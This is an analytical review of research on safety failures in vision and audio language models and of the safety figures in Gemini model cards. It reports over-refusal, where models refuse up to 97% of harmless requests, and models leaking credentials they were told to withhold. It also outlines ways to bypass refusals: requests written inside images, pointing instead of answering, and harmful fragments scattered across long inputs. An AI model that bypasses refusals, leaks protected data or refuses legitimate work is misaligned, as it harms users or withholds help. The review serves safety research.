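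Llama-2-Chat was extremely cautious, and the fall in its over-refusal from 68% to 19.6% shows that some of the caution it lost was excessive. But the same training on Vicuna, a less cautious text model, raised violations on text from 11.6% to 58.7% while over-refusal barely changed, from 27.3% to 25.3%. Vicuna therefore became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not simply more willing to answer everything.

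### Overwritten layers or displaced inputs

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms for the loss of refusals. Fine-tuning may overwrite the layers that produce refusals, or it may leave those layers intact while an image moves the model's internal state into a region where it never learned to refuse.

To test for overwriting, Lee and colleagues first examined layers 6 to 14, which an earlier study had identified as important for recognising harmful requests. They gave the model harmful questions before and after vision training and compared its hidden states. Cosine similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. This is weak evidence of overwriting by itself, because the deepest layers changed more and a change in one layer carries forward to all later layers.

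Freezing groups of layers during the second stage of training gave stronger evidence:

| Frozen layers | Violations, text | Violations, images | Accuracy on visual benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 65.2 |
| 15–31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 48.3 |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the violation rate on text, and it did so at no cost in visual accuracy. Freezing 17 later layers didn't help, so the benefit did not come simply from training fewer weights. However, the violation rate remained far above the original model's 10.4%, and on images it fell by less than 6 points. (The unfrozen model's text score here is 58.6%, not the 54.4% in the main results, so differences of a few points mean little.)

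The main evidence for displacement comes from Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They gave 1,110 harmful requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B, each paired with a harmless picture that the request did not depend on. The model violated the policy on 61.5% of the pairs, compared with 1.9% for the requests alone and 5.5% when a written caption replaced the picture. With a blank image, the rate was nearly as high as with a real one, at 56.9%. Overwritten layers can't explain these gaps, because the weights and the requests were the same in every condition.

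Liu and colleagues then plotted the model's hidden states at the last token of the input, and inputs with images formed a separate cluster from inputs without them. To test whether this separation mattered, they moved the states back while the model was running. If h is the hidden state, the corrected state is

h(request, image) + α [h(request) − h(request, blank image)].

The bracket estimates how the mere presence of an image changes the state, and α sets how much of that change to undo. A separate correction for each request cut violations from 61.5% to 3.2%, and one shared direction cut them to 5.4%. Scores on ScienceQA, a test of school science, fell by about 2 points. The 1.2% result for blank images is unsurprising, because with α = 1 the formula returns the text-only state for those images, so the model should refuse about as often as it does on text. The team didn't test harmless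 requests that sound risky, so the correction may have made the model refuse more requests of all kinds.

In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.71 across a handful of models between violation rates and the distance between image and text representations. With so few models, other differences between them could explain the correlation. But when the team added a penalty on this distance to the first stage of vision training, violations fell by up to 16.3% without any safety data.

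Overwriting should increase violations on typed requests as well, since these pass through the same altered layers, whereas displacement should increase them only when an image is present. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest that both occur. Lee and colleagues measured a 58.7% violation rate on text for this model, while Liu and colleagues measured 1.9%, probably because the first test relied mostly on adversarial requests and the second on openly harmful ones. After vision training, the model seems to have still refused openly harmful typed requests but often not adversarial ones, and adding an image made it fail to refuse many of the openly harmful requests too.

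Displacement is an incomplete explanation, because an image can also make a model stricter. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, which gave 22 settings. The image made the model refuse clearly more in 10 settings and clearly less in 7. If images only took a model outside the region where it had learned to refuse, refusals should always fall.

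In two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the effect of a blank image on refusals of harmful requests depended on the training data. In the version trained without safety examples, the image lowered refusals from 61.8% to 29.3%. In the version whose training included safety examples with images, the same image raised refusals from 87.2% to 95.4%. Preventing later tokens from attending to the image restored most of the lost refusals in the first version. The image therefore shifts the model's internal state, but whether that shift favours refusing or answering depends on what the model learned to do with images.

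### What each remedy cost

Lee and colleagues tried adding VLGuard, a safety dataset with images, either during vision training or in a separate stage afterwards. They also tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), implemented as DPO on pairs of safer and less safe answers. For the RLHF test they used Tulu-2, a text model with the same architecture as Llama-2 but no earlier preference training. MME scores here are percentages, not point totals.

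| Model and remedy | Violations, text | Violations, images | Over-refusal | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, vision training only | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 65.3 | 61.2 |
| Safety data in the mix | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 66.1 | 61.2 |
| Safety data afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 2.0 |
| Tulu-2, vision training only | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 66.3 | 63.2 |
| DPO, text preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 66.5 | 63.0 |
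| DPO, image preferences | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 65.3 | 50.2 |

Mixing in safety data barely lowered scores on these tests, but the violation rate on text was still 44.8%. The average for images combines uneven results, with violation rates close to zero on two of the three tests and 39.5% on the third, SIUO.

A separate safety stage nearly eliminated violations on both text and images, but it brought over-refusal back to 73.2%. Visual scores also fell sharply, though almost all of the drop was on MME, where the model scored 2.0%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was refusing or answering in the wrong form. It lost only 5 points on MMBench. DPO on image preferences gave results in between, reducing violations but tripling over-refusal.

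Lee and colleagues recommend merging weights instead. They took the model that had gone through the separate safety stage and another that had received extra training on conversations about images, and averaged them weight by weight:

merged weights = 0.4 × safety model + 0.6 × conversation model.

The merged Llama-2 model had violation rates of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images. Its average accuracy on visual benchmarks was 61.6%, compared with 64.3% for the model with vision training only. However, the team chose the merging setting of 0.4 using the same kinds of test that it then reported. The losses were much larger on Vicuna, where merging lowered visual accuracy from 61.1% to 49.4% and raised over-refusal from 25.3% to 31.1%.

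XSTest contains only text, so it can miss over-refusal that appears when a user attaches an image. Results from two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest that training on safety examples greatly increases this over-refusal. With a blank image attached, the version trained without safety examples refused 4.8% of the harmless requests in the test by Zhang and colleagues, and the version trained with them refused 71.9%. The problem did not show up on ordinary benchmarks. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with the same safety data in the mix scored slightly higher on ScienceQA than the standard model.

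Newer models show a similar trade-off. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons about images before it answers, on several safety datasets. Fine-tuning on VLGuard cut the model's violation rate from 58.1% to 0.5% but raised over-refusal from 30.7% to 97.4%, making it nearly useless for requests that sound sensitive.

Part of the damage seems to depend on which model writes the training answers. When a stronger model wrote them, violations fell to 2.8% and over-refusal rose to 71.7%. When LLaVA-CoT wrote its own answers to the same prompts, with guidance on which requests to refuse, violations fell to 1.7% and over-refusal rose to 55.9%. Both runs used the same learning rate and LoRA adapter size. As in the RL experiments, training on the model's own answers did less damage, though over-refusal still ended up well above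 where it started.

### The same request in text and in an image

Lee and colleagues used different requests in their text and image tests, so their results can't show how much the input type itself matters. In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) converted existing text tests by replacing part of each harmful request with an image of the same words. They tested two sizes each of LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5, and all four models refused less often after the conversion. The drop was largest on medical requests, which the models had usually refused as text. They had rarely refused text requests about cyberattacks and hate speech, so those refusal rates had little room to fall.

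These models were poor at reading words in pictures and often misunderstood even harmless requests in the new format, so Downer and colleagues counted an answer as a violation only if it was relevant to the request. A human check of 80 examples found that a quarter still had some of the harmful wording in the text after conversion, which may have made the drop look smaller than it was.

The most useful recent measurement is by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*. They gave ten open models 472 harmful requests, first as typed text and then as text inside an image, with a neutral typed question. The table shows the percentage of requests the models refused.

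| Model | Typed | Inside an image |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 |

The gap in refusal rates between typed requests and requests written in an image has narrowed in the better recent models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 12 points less often when the request was in an image, while Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B showed no difference beyond noise. Gemma-4-31B refused more often when the request was in an image. This may be partly because newer models read text in images well enough to trigger the refusals they learned from text. Li and colleagues found about 90 neurons per model that drive refusals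 of typed requests. Disabling them also lowered refusals by 20 points on average when the harmful content was in a picture and the typed question was neutral.

The table is weak evidence about borderline requests, because the team kept only requests that models consistently refuse as text. Other recent tests still show a gap. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that moving whole instructions into an image raised the violation rate by an average of 11.6 points across three models. In LLaVA-CoT, a typed instruction to refuse cut violations from 55.6% to zero on typed requests, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% on requests inside images. That comparison is slightly uneven, because LLaVA-CoT doesn't use its usual reasoning mode when there is no image.

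*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual test, reports the opposite pattern, with violation rates of 47.2% when the harm was mainly in the text and 32.3% when it was mainly in the image. But it used different requests for the two conditions, so the text requests may have been harder to refuse.

The blank-image effect that Liu and colleagues found in 2024 also persists in MiMo-VL-7B, where adding a blank image lowered refusals of harmful requests from 93.9% to 69.6%. It made no clear difference in Qwen3.5-9B or the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The 2026 tests didn't include the text models these systems were built from, so they can't show whether vision training still weakens refusals of typed requests.

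A model can also refuse nearly all harmful requests because it refuses too much in general. Qwen3.5-9B refused every request inside an image. With its reasoning mode off, it also refused 87.4% of the harmless but risky-sounding requests that Zhang and colleagues gave it as plain text.

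## Whether safety training on one input type protects another

Adding vision to a text model can weaken its refusals, and safety examples with images can restore them. Recent studies suggest that the ability to recognise familiar harmful content carries over to new input types. Refusals carry over less reliably, especially when a request calls for an unfamiliar kind of answer or when the danger lies in something other than the words.

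### A filter tested on an input type missing from its training

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from a content filter, a separate model that labels inputs as safe or unsafe. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) built one from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts text, images, video and audio. The researchers fine-tuned it on more than 210,000 examples, each with a label and an explanation written by another model. They also trained versions that each left one of the four input types out of the training data, then tested each version on the type left out. The table gives F1 scores.

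| Input type tested | Before safety training | Type left out of training | Type included in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 77.4 | 80.1 |
| Images | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Video | 66.5 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 65.1 | 64.6 |

(For text, the paper prints 84.7 and 88.1 as F1 scores, but it seems to have swapped them with the accuracy figures. Its average F1 scores, 79.4 and 81.8, also appear to leave out audio.)

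Training on the other three types produced about four fifths of the possible improvement on text and video, and over nine tenths on images. On audio, the filter did slightly better without audio training. One of the two audio tests consists of written requests converted to speech. The version trained without text did worse on this test, which lowered the average for versions trained on audio. Text examples therefore helped the filter judge speech, though partly because the speech contained similar sentences.

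A filter has an easier task than an assistant because it applies one fixed test to every input and its training doesn't reward it for being helpful. An assistant has to recognise the danger while working on the user's request, then refuse even though it was trained to comply.

Models often answer requests that they can identify as harmful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, gave Gemini-3-Flash typed jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The model classified 78.4% of these prompts as unsafe when asked to judge them, but refused only 17.4% when responding to them. A filter's scores on an input type not covered in training are therefore weak evidence of whether an assistant with the same training would refuse.

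### Strengthening neurons that input types share

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, tested transfer in assistants. They looked for neurons that respond to harmful requests in text, images and audio alike. A neuron here is one entry of the vector φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x inside a feed-forward network. Its score is

|āᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖,

where āᵢ is the average value of neuron i over a set of prompts and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of column i of W_down, which determines how strongly the neuron affects the token's vector.

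In each layer, the team selected the 3% of neurons with the highest scores on harmful requests and excluded any that were also in the top 3% on harmless ones. They did this separately for text, images and audio, then kept only the neurons on all three lists. Switching these off raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average violation rate from 29.1% to 45.2%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 30.4%.

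They then strengthened the shared neurons, either by tripling their values while the model was running or by fine-tuning only those neurons on safe answers. They used no video data to find or strengthen the neurons. On Video-SafetyBench, a test of harmful requests with videos, Qwen2.5-Omni's violation rate fell from 30.6% to 13.9% with tripling and to 16.6% with fine-tuning. VITA-1.5's fell from 33.7% to 22.7% with either method.

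Over-refusal changed little, at least on text. Qwen2.5-Omni already refused 41.3% of harmless prompts in one test, and the rate was 42.0% with tripling and 41.0% with fine-tuning. SARSteer, a method designed for audio models, raised it to 59.3%. The team didn't report over-refusal on harmless videos.

Video is also a fairly easy case for transfer, because models process it as a series of images. The choice of neurons may matter less than the safety examples. On the tests without video, ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights cut Qwen2.5-Omni's violation rate from 29.1% to 7.3%, while fine-tuning only the shared neurons on the same examples cut it to 4.6%. There is no video result for ordinary fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether targeting shared neurons improved transfer to video.

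Li and colleagues found much less evidence of shared safety neurons. They identified roughly 90 neurons per model that drive refusals of typed requests, and also searched for neurons that drive refusals of harmful pictures paired with a neutral typed question. They found at most nine of these per model, and switching them off had no consistent effect on how the models responded to new pictures. The studies are compatible if harmful pictures trigger refusals mainly through neurons that are also used for text.

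If so, models should refuse more often when a picture contains harmful words than when it shows a harmful scene. Li and colleagues found this pattern when they presented the same harmful requests in both ways. The ten models they tested refused an average of 88% of the time when the request was written in the picture and 65% when the picture showed a related scene. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the rates were 61.7% and 10.4%. However, a scene can be more ambiguous than a sentence, so some of the models' answers to the scenes may have been reasonable.

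Refusals learned from text can also be applied directly to images. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) computes a refusal direction from a model's hidden states on text and adds it when the input is an image. This raised refusals of unsafe images without multimodal training data. But the hidden states of safe images also lay towards the refusal side, so the method could not separate safe images from unsafe ones until it subtracted what images have in common.

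### Refusing a question but pointing to the answer

The clearest case of safety training failing to transfer involves a change in the form of the answer rather than the input. Many vision models can mark a place in a picture with a point or a box, which a robot or a program can act on. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, wrote 15,401 harmful requests in two versions. Both used the same picture and question, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a location. For example, a request might ask which object to place on a fast conveyor belt so that it would hit someone.

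Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused far less often when asked to point. Their average refusal rate fell from 62.9% to 19.4% on direct harm, from 75.9% to 16.7% on social stereotypes, and from 43.8% to 12.7% on physical safety around robots. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning first, and that reasoning favored refusing 64.5% of the stereotype requests, but the model still marked someone in over 99% of them.

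System prompts telling the models to refuse dangerous requests helped only partly, even when they offered a set of dummy coordinates to use as a refusal. Fine-tuning worked much better. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B on refusals about direct harm and stereotypes, in both forms, along with harmless requests and ordinary pointing tasks. They then repeated the training with safety data in only one form:

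| Safety data for Qwen3-VL-8B | Pointing refusals, direct harm | Pointing refusals, robot safety | Question refusals, robot safety | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 4.9 | 45.7 | 15.3 |
| Both forms | 96.5 | 68.9 | 79.9 | 24.7 |
| Questions only | 1.8 | 3.0 | 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Pointing only | 94.2 | 71.3 | 84.8 | 55.0 |

The refusal rate rose from 4.9% to 68.9% (from 8 to 113 of 164 requests) even though the training data did not include robot safety. This is good evidence that refusals can transfer to a new subject. They transferred best to requests that would hurt people. The trained model refused 97.2% of these, compared with 59.0% of requests to damage the robot and 64.0% of requests to damage property.

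Training the model to refuse pointing requests also made it refuse more questions, but training it to refuse questions didn't make it refuse more pointing requests. The comparison is uneven because the version trained on questions saw only 20 refusals, while the other saw 100. The version trained on questions also saw 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks that the model always carried out, which probably taught it to comply whenever a request asked for a location. Still, 20 refusals were enough to make it refuse more questions, so a lack of data can't easily explain why its refusals of pointing requests didn't increase at all.

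Harmless training examples also had to match the form of the request. When trained on safety data for pointing only, the model refused 55.0% of the harmless questions in MOSSBench, an image-based test of over-refusal. When the team left out harmless examples designed to resemble harmful requests, the model refused at least 99.8% of harmful pointing requests but also every harmless one in the stereotype test.

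The over-refusal rate of 24.7% after training on both forms is low compared with the rates from other methods. Shayegani and colleagues cite results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning version of the model, which refused 21.0% of MOSSBench before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on VLGuard raised this to 95.0%, and fine-tuning on Think-in-Safety, another safety dataset, raised it to 64.0%. The two versions may respond differently to the same training, but the difference in training data probably also contributes to a gap this large.

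### Harm that appears only when inputs are combined

Some harmful requests contain no harmful words. A user might ask how to swap the parts of "this mechanical item" and attach a picture of a gun. In other cases, neither the text nor the picture is harmful alone. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "I want to fly" paired with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop, which together suggest suicide. Safety training on text teaches a model to refuse harmful language, which these requests don't contain. Checking the picture separately wouldn't help in the rooftop example either, because many harmless photographs show people on rooftops.

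In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the picture. They also examined 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them, the model had overlooked the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, it had taken the relevant content into account but raised no safety concern. In one example, the model correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice on changing its parts.

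The team also measured attention in the layers most involved in refusing. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while dangerous parts of images received 3.0% of the attention to images. These shares aren't directly comparable, because an image usually has far more tokens than a short question, so each part would receive a smaller share anyway.

What a model learned from harmful text can still help with combined harm. The team started from the direction

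v = average state for harmful text − average state for risky combinations,

using harmful text that the model refused and combinations that it answered. They adjusted v with 300 risky combinations and 217 harmless questions, then added it to the model's hidden states shortly before the layers that produce refusals. On SIUO, a test in which neither the text nor the picture is harmful alone, Qwen3-VL-8B's violation rate fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model had not simply begun refusing everything. The method needed examples of combined harm, however, so it doesn't show that training on text alone would protect against such requests.

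When Zhu and colleagues trained a filter on labels without explanations, it got better at judging each input type separately. But it did worse than the untrained model on two of the three tests that combined inputs, video with text and audio with text. When the training included explanations, the filter improved on all three combined tests.

### Harmful words and warning signs in speech

Models treat spoken requests most like typed ones when the wording itself is harmful. In *VoxSafeBench*, models refused such requests about as often in speech as in text. Every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of them, while Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% in typed English and 92.1% in clear speech. Jailbreaks spread over several turns broke these safeguards in both forms, but refusal rates fell further for typed requests, to below 15% for most models.

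Other tests found that models refused spoken requests less often than typed ones. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) compared typed requests with synthetic speech in six emotional tones. Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 0.96% of typed requests and an average of 4.98% of spoken ones. For Typhoon-audio, the rates were 56.35% and 79.59%. Both models did worst with a neutral voice, so speech weakened refusals even without an emotional tone.

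Protection of private information also transferred poorly from text to speech in some models. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format or save credentials they were supposed to withhold, such as account numbers. Gemini-3-Pro revealed 23.9% of them when the request was typed and 77.7% when it was spoken clearly. The open models revealed most of them in either form, so they had less protection to transfer.

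The largest failures came when the words were harmless and only the voice or background indicated a risk. In one test, a child asks how to use a power drill, and the model should mention the child's age and suggest getting help from an adult. A system prompt reminded the models that the speaker's voice might matter.

| Model | Identified a child's voice when asked (%) | Took it into account in the answer (%) | Did so when the text said the speaker was a child (%) |
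|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni, with reasoning | 92.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5 | 0.0 | – |

Gemini-3-Pro could usually recognise the child's voice and could usually identify what to do about a child, but it often failed to connect the two. The test gives no credit for general safety advice that doesn't mention the child, so its scores somewhat understate how cautious the models' answers were. The child's voice was also synthetic, but when the team replaced synthetic speech with human recordings in four other tests, average scores changed by at most 3.2 points.

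*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used real voices throughout to test eight models on harmful requests and stereotypes in five European languages. The rate of fully unsafe answers ranged from 1.1% for GPT-realtime-2 to 21.9% for Voxtral, and averaged 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages. GPT-realtime-2's low rate was partly luck, since another 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request.

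Adding a recording of silence or background noise to a typed request also made problematic answers more common. A blank image can have a similar effect, though an image can also make a model stricter. Zhang and colleagues found that photographs shift refusals in the same direction as blank images, while adding text of the same length mostly doesn't. A second input type can therefore change how a model responds to a typed request even when it adds no information.

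### Refusals as inputs get longer

Refusals may not carry over fully from short texts to very long ones, even though both use the same kind of tokens. *LongSafety* (2025) found that the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 models fell steadily as the text accompanying an instruction grew. However, the shortest versions kept the passages most relevant to the instruction, so relevance changed along with length. The results suggest that relevance affected some models more than length did.

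Refusal rates don't always fall as inputs get longer. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and found that their refusal rates changed unpredictably as padding lengthened their input. Some models refused much more often past a certain amount of padding. This may not have been a safety response, because performance had also dropped sharply by the time the input reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept more than a million. An agent that has lost track of its task may decline to continue, and this would be counted as a safety refusal.

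*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test closer to combined harm. It splits a harmful request into fragments, scatters them through up to 64,000 tokens of text and asks a neutral question that requires the model to combine them. An answer counts as unsafe only if it fully achieves the harmful goal, so a model that can't find the fragments scores as safe. Its violation rate could therefore rise as it gets better at finding information in long inputs, even if its willingness to refuse stays the same.

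## Safety results by input type in Google's Gemini model cards

Google publishes safety results for its commercial Gemini models in model cards, short documents that also cover each model's training, test scores and limits. The card's safety table has separate rows for text prompts and image prompts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) shows that the model violated Google's policies more often than its predecessor on both types of prompt, and that the increase was larger for image prompts.

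### What the Gemini 2.5 Flash card reports

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts text, images, audio and video, and answers in text. Its model card, last updated in June 2025, compares it with Gemini 2.0 Flash. An automated test checks each model's answers against Google's content policies, which cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus.

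The safety rows give the new model's violation rate minus the old model's, in percentage points, so a plus sign means the new model broke the policies more often. In the rows for tone and instruction following, a plus sign means an improvement. The card prints improvements in green and regressions in red.

In the April preview, violations were 4.1 points higher than for Gemini 2.0 Flash on text prompts and 9.6 points higher on image prompts. In the final release, they were 8.7 points higher on text and 12.9 points higher on images. Results on a separate test in several languages barely changed, falling 0.49 points in the preview and rising 1.55 in the final release. Instruction following, which Google defines as the ability to follow instructions while remaining safe, rose 30.1 points in the preview and 33.5 in the final release.

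The preview therefore had most of the gain in instruction following with less than half of the rise in text violations. Between the preview and the final release, instruction following improved by 3.4 points while text violations rose by 4.6. If Google was trading some safety for helpfulness, the second step added much less helpfulness per point of added violations than the first.

### Google's explanation

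Google attributes the change to training that made the model follow instructions more closely, and says new models are more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones may have wrongly refused. Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". They found that the real losses mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction.

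Finally, Google ran "assurance evaluations". Staff outside the model's development team run these tests and keep the prompts secret from the developers so they can't train the model to pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed similarly to Gemini 2.0 Flash in the tests of content safety, including child safety.

The explanation is plausible. A classifier is unlikely to flag a refusal, so false positives can raise the measured violation rate if the new model answers more often. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers and no refusals. If the old model answers 20% of the prompts and the new one answers 60%, all harmlessly, the measured violation rate would rise 4 points, from 2% to 6%.

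But greater willingness to answer should also have raised violations in other languages, where they rose by only 1.55 points. The multilingual test may use more clear-cut requests, or its classifier may miss more violations. Google doesn't discuss the difference.

The card also doesn't explain why violations rose more on images than on text. One possible reason is that the new model understands images better. It scored 79.7% on MMMU, compared with 71.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a model that misreads a harmful request in a picture can't fulfil it. The older model was also tested for capability without the step-by-step reasoning that Google calls thinking. The card doesn't state whether the safety tests used thinking, which can change how often a model refuses.

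The assurance result is encouraging but hard to reconcile with the 12.9-point rise. The secret prompts may focus on more serious harm, or "similar" may cover fairly large changes. The card gives no figures for these tests and doesn't separate the results by input type.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can repeat the public capability tests, but not the safety tests, because Google doesn't publish the prompts, the classifier or the flagged answers. It also doesn't say how many answers its staff reviewed or what share they judged to be false positives. The good reason for keeping the assurance prompts secret doesn't apply to these figures.

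An outsider could still test the main claim by sending both models the same harmful requests, once as typed text and once inside an image, along with harmless requests that only sound risky. If Google is right, the newer model should answer many more of the harmless requests and produce few seriously harmful answers. The tester would need direct access to the models, because the safety filters in Google's products could hide a difference between them.

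Google published results that made its new model look worse. When Google released the card for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, an AI governance expert complained to Fortune that the card lacked key safety results, such as details of attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers.

### The same rise from two starting points

If Gemini 2.0 Flash had violated the policies on 2% of image prompts, a rise of 9.6 points would bring the preview to 11.6%, nearly six times the original rate. If it had started at 20%, the same rise would bring the preview to 29.6%, about one and a half times the original rate. Both rises would add 96 violations per 1,000 prompts, but the first would weaken a safeguard that had almost always worked, while the second would weaken one that had already failed on a fifth of prompts.

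The starting rate also affects how much of the rise could be due to chance. With 100 prompts per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points if the starting rate were 2% and 12 points if it were 20%. A rise of 9.6 points would be statistically significant in the first case but not in the second.

Because no rate can be below zero, the differences imply that the final version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a measured violation rate of at least 12.9% on image prompts and 8.7% on text prompts, including false positives. Both rates could be far higher.

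### Later cards

In later cards, Google kept the text and image rows but replaced the instruction-following row with one for unjustified refusals, its term for over-refusal. The later figures below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and its cards for *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). All figures are changes in percentage points, and negative numbers are improvements.

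| Model | Compared with | Text | Several languages | Images | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash preview, April 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | −0.49 | +9.6 | – |
| 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | – |
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite, March 2026 | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | −14.41 |
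| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash improved on text and image safety while refusing fewer borderline requests. (Google began labelling the refusal row "lower is better" only in July 2026, but the earlier cards seem to use the same direction.) These results suggest that the rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash's violations wasn't an unavoidable result of making the model more helpful, though they don't refute Google's account of it.

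Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows the largest improvement in the table. Its predecessor must have violated the policies on at least 21.7% of image prompts. The newer model's unjustified refusals also fell, so it didn't achieve the reduction by refusing more borderline requests. Text violations fell by only 1.18 points, so violation rates for text and image prompts can change by very different amounts between versions.

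Google's summaries of these results are somewhat generous. Google wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on safety, although violations rose slightly in two of the three safety rows. All three changes were tiny. At violation rates near 5%, distinguishing a change of 0.1 points from chance would take about 365,000 prompts per model. Google also cited the 5.45-point multilingual gain in Gemini 3.6 Flash as evidence that the model outperformed its predecessor, but described the 5.4-point loss in Gemini 3.8 Flash as a slight regression.

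*Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of all its cards, also lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October 2026. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines whether that model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, manipulate people or escape human control. These risks are more extreme than the ordinary policy violations in the table.

### Has image safety lagged behind text safety?

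The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that safety has fared worse on images than on text, but the later releases add little evidence for this. Counting only the final version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the change on images was worse than the change on text in five of the eight releases. Eight coin tosses would produce at least five heads 36% of the time, so this could be chance. The releases also include three lines of models (Flash, Flash-Lite and Pro), and some of the gaps are well under a point.

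The changes reported for the Flash line cannot validly be added up, because Google changes its tests and warns in each card that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. From 2.0 to 3.8, the changes sum to a rise of 1.1 points on text and 10.6 on images, but this does not show that Google undid nearly all of the damage on text and very little of it on images.

The most likely explanation for the four zeros in the image column is that Google replaced many of the test's prompts or corrected many false positives at some point before May 2026. If about 10% of the answers to image prompts had been violations, chance alone should have changed the rate a little between versions, so four zeros in a row are more likely if the models had almost no violations left on this test. But if Google had kept the test it used in June 2025, Gemini 3 Flash would have had a violation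 rate of at least 10.6%, which is the minimum of 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash less the later improvement of 2.3 points.

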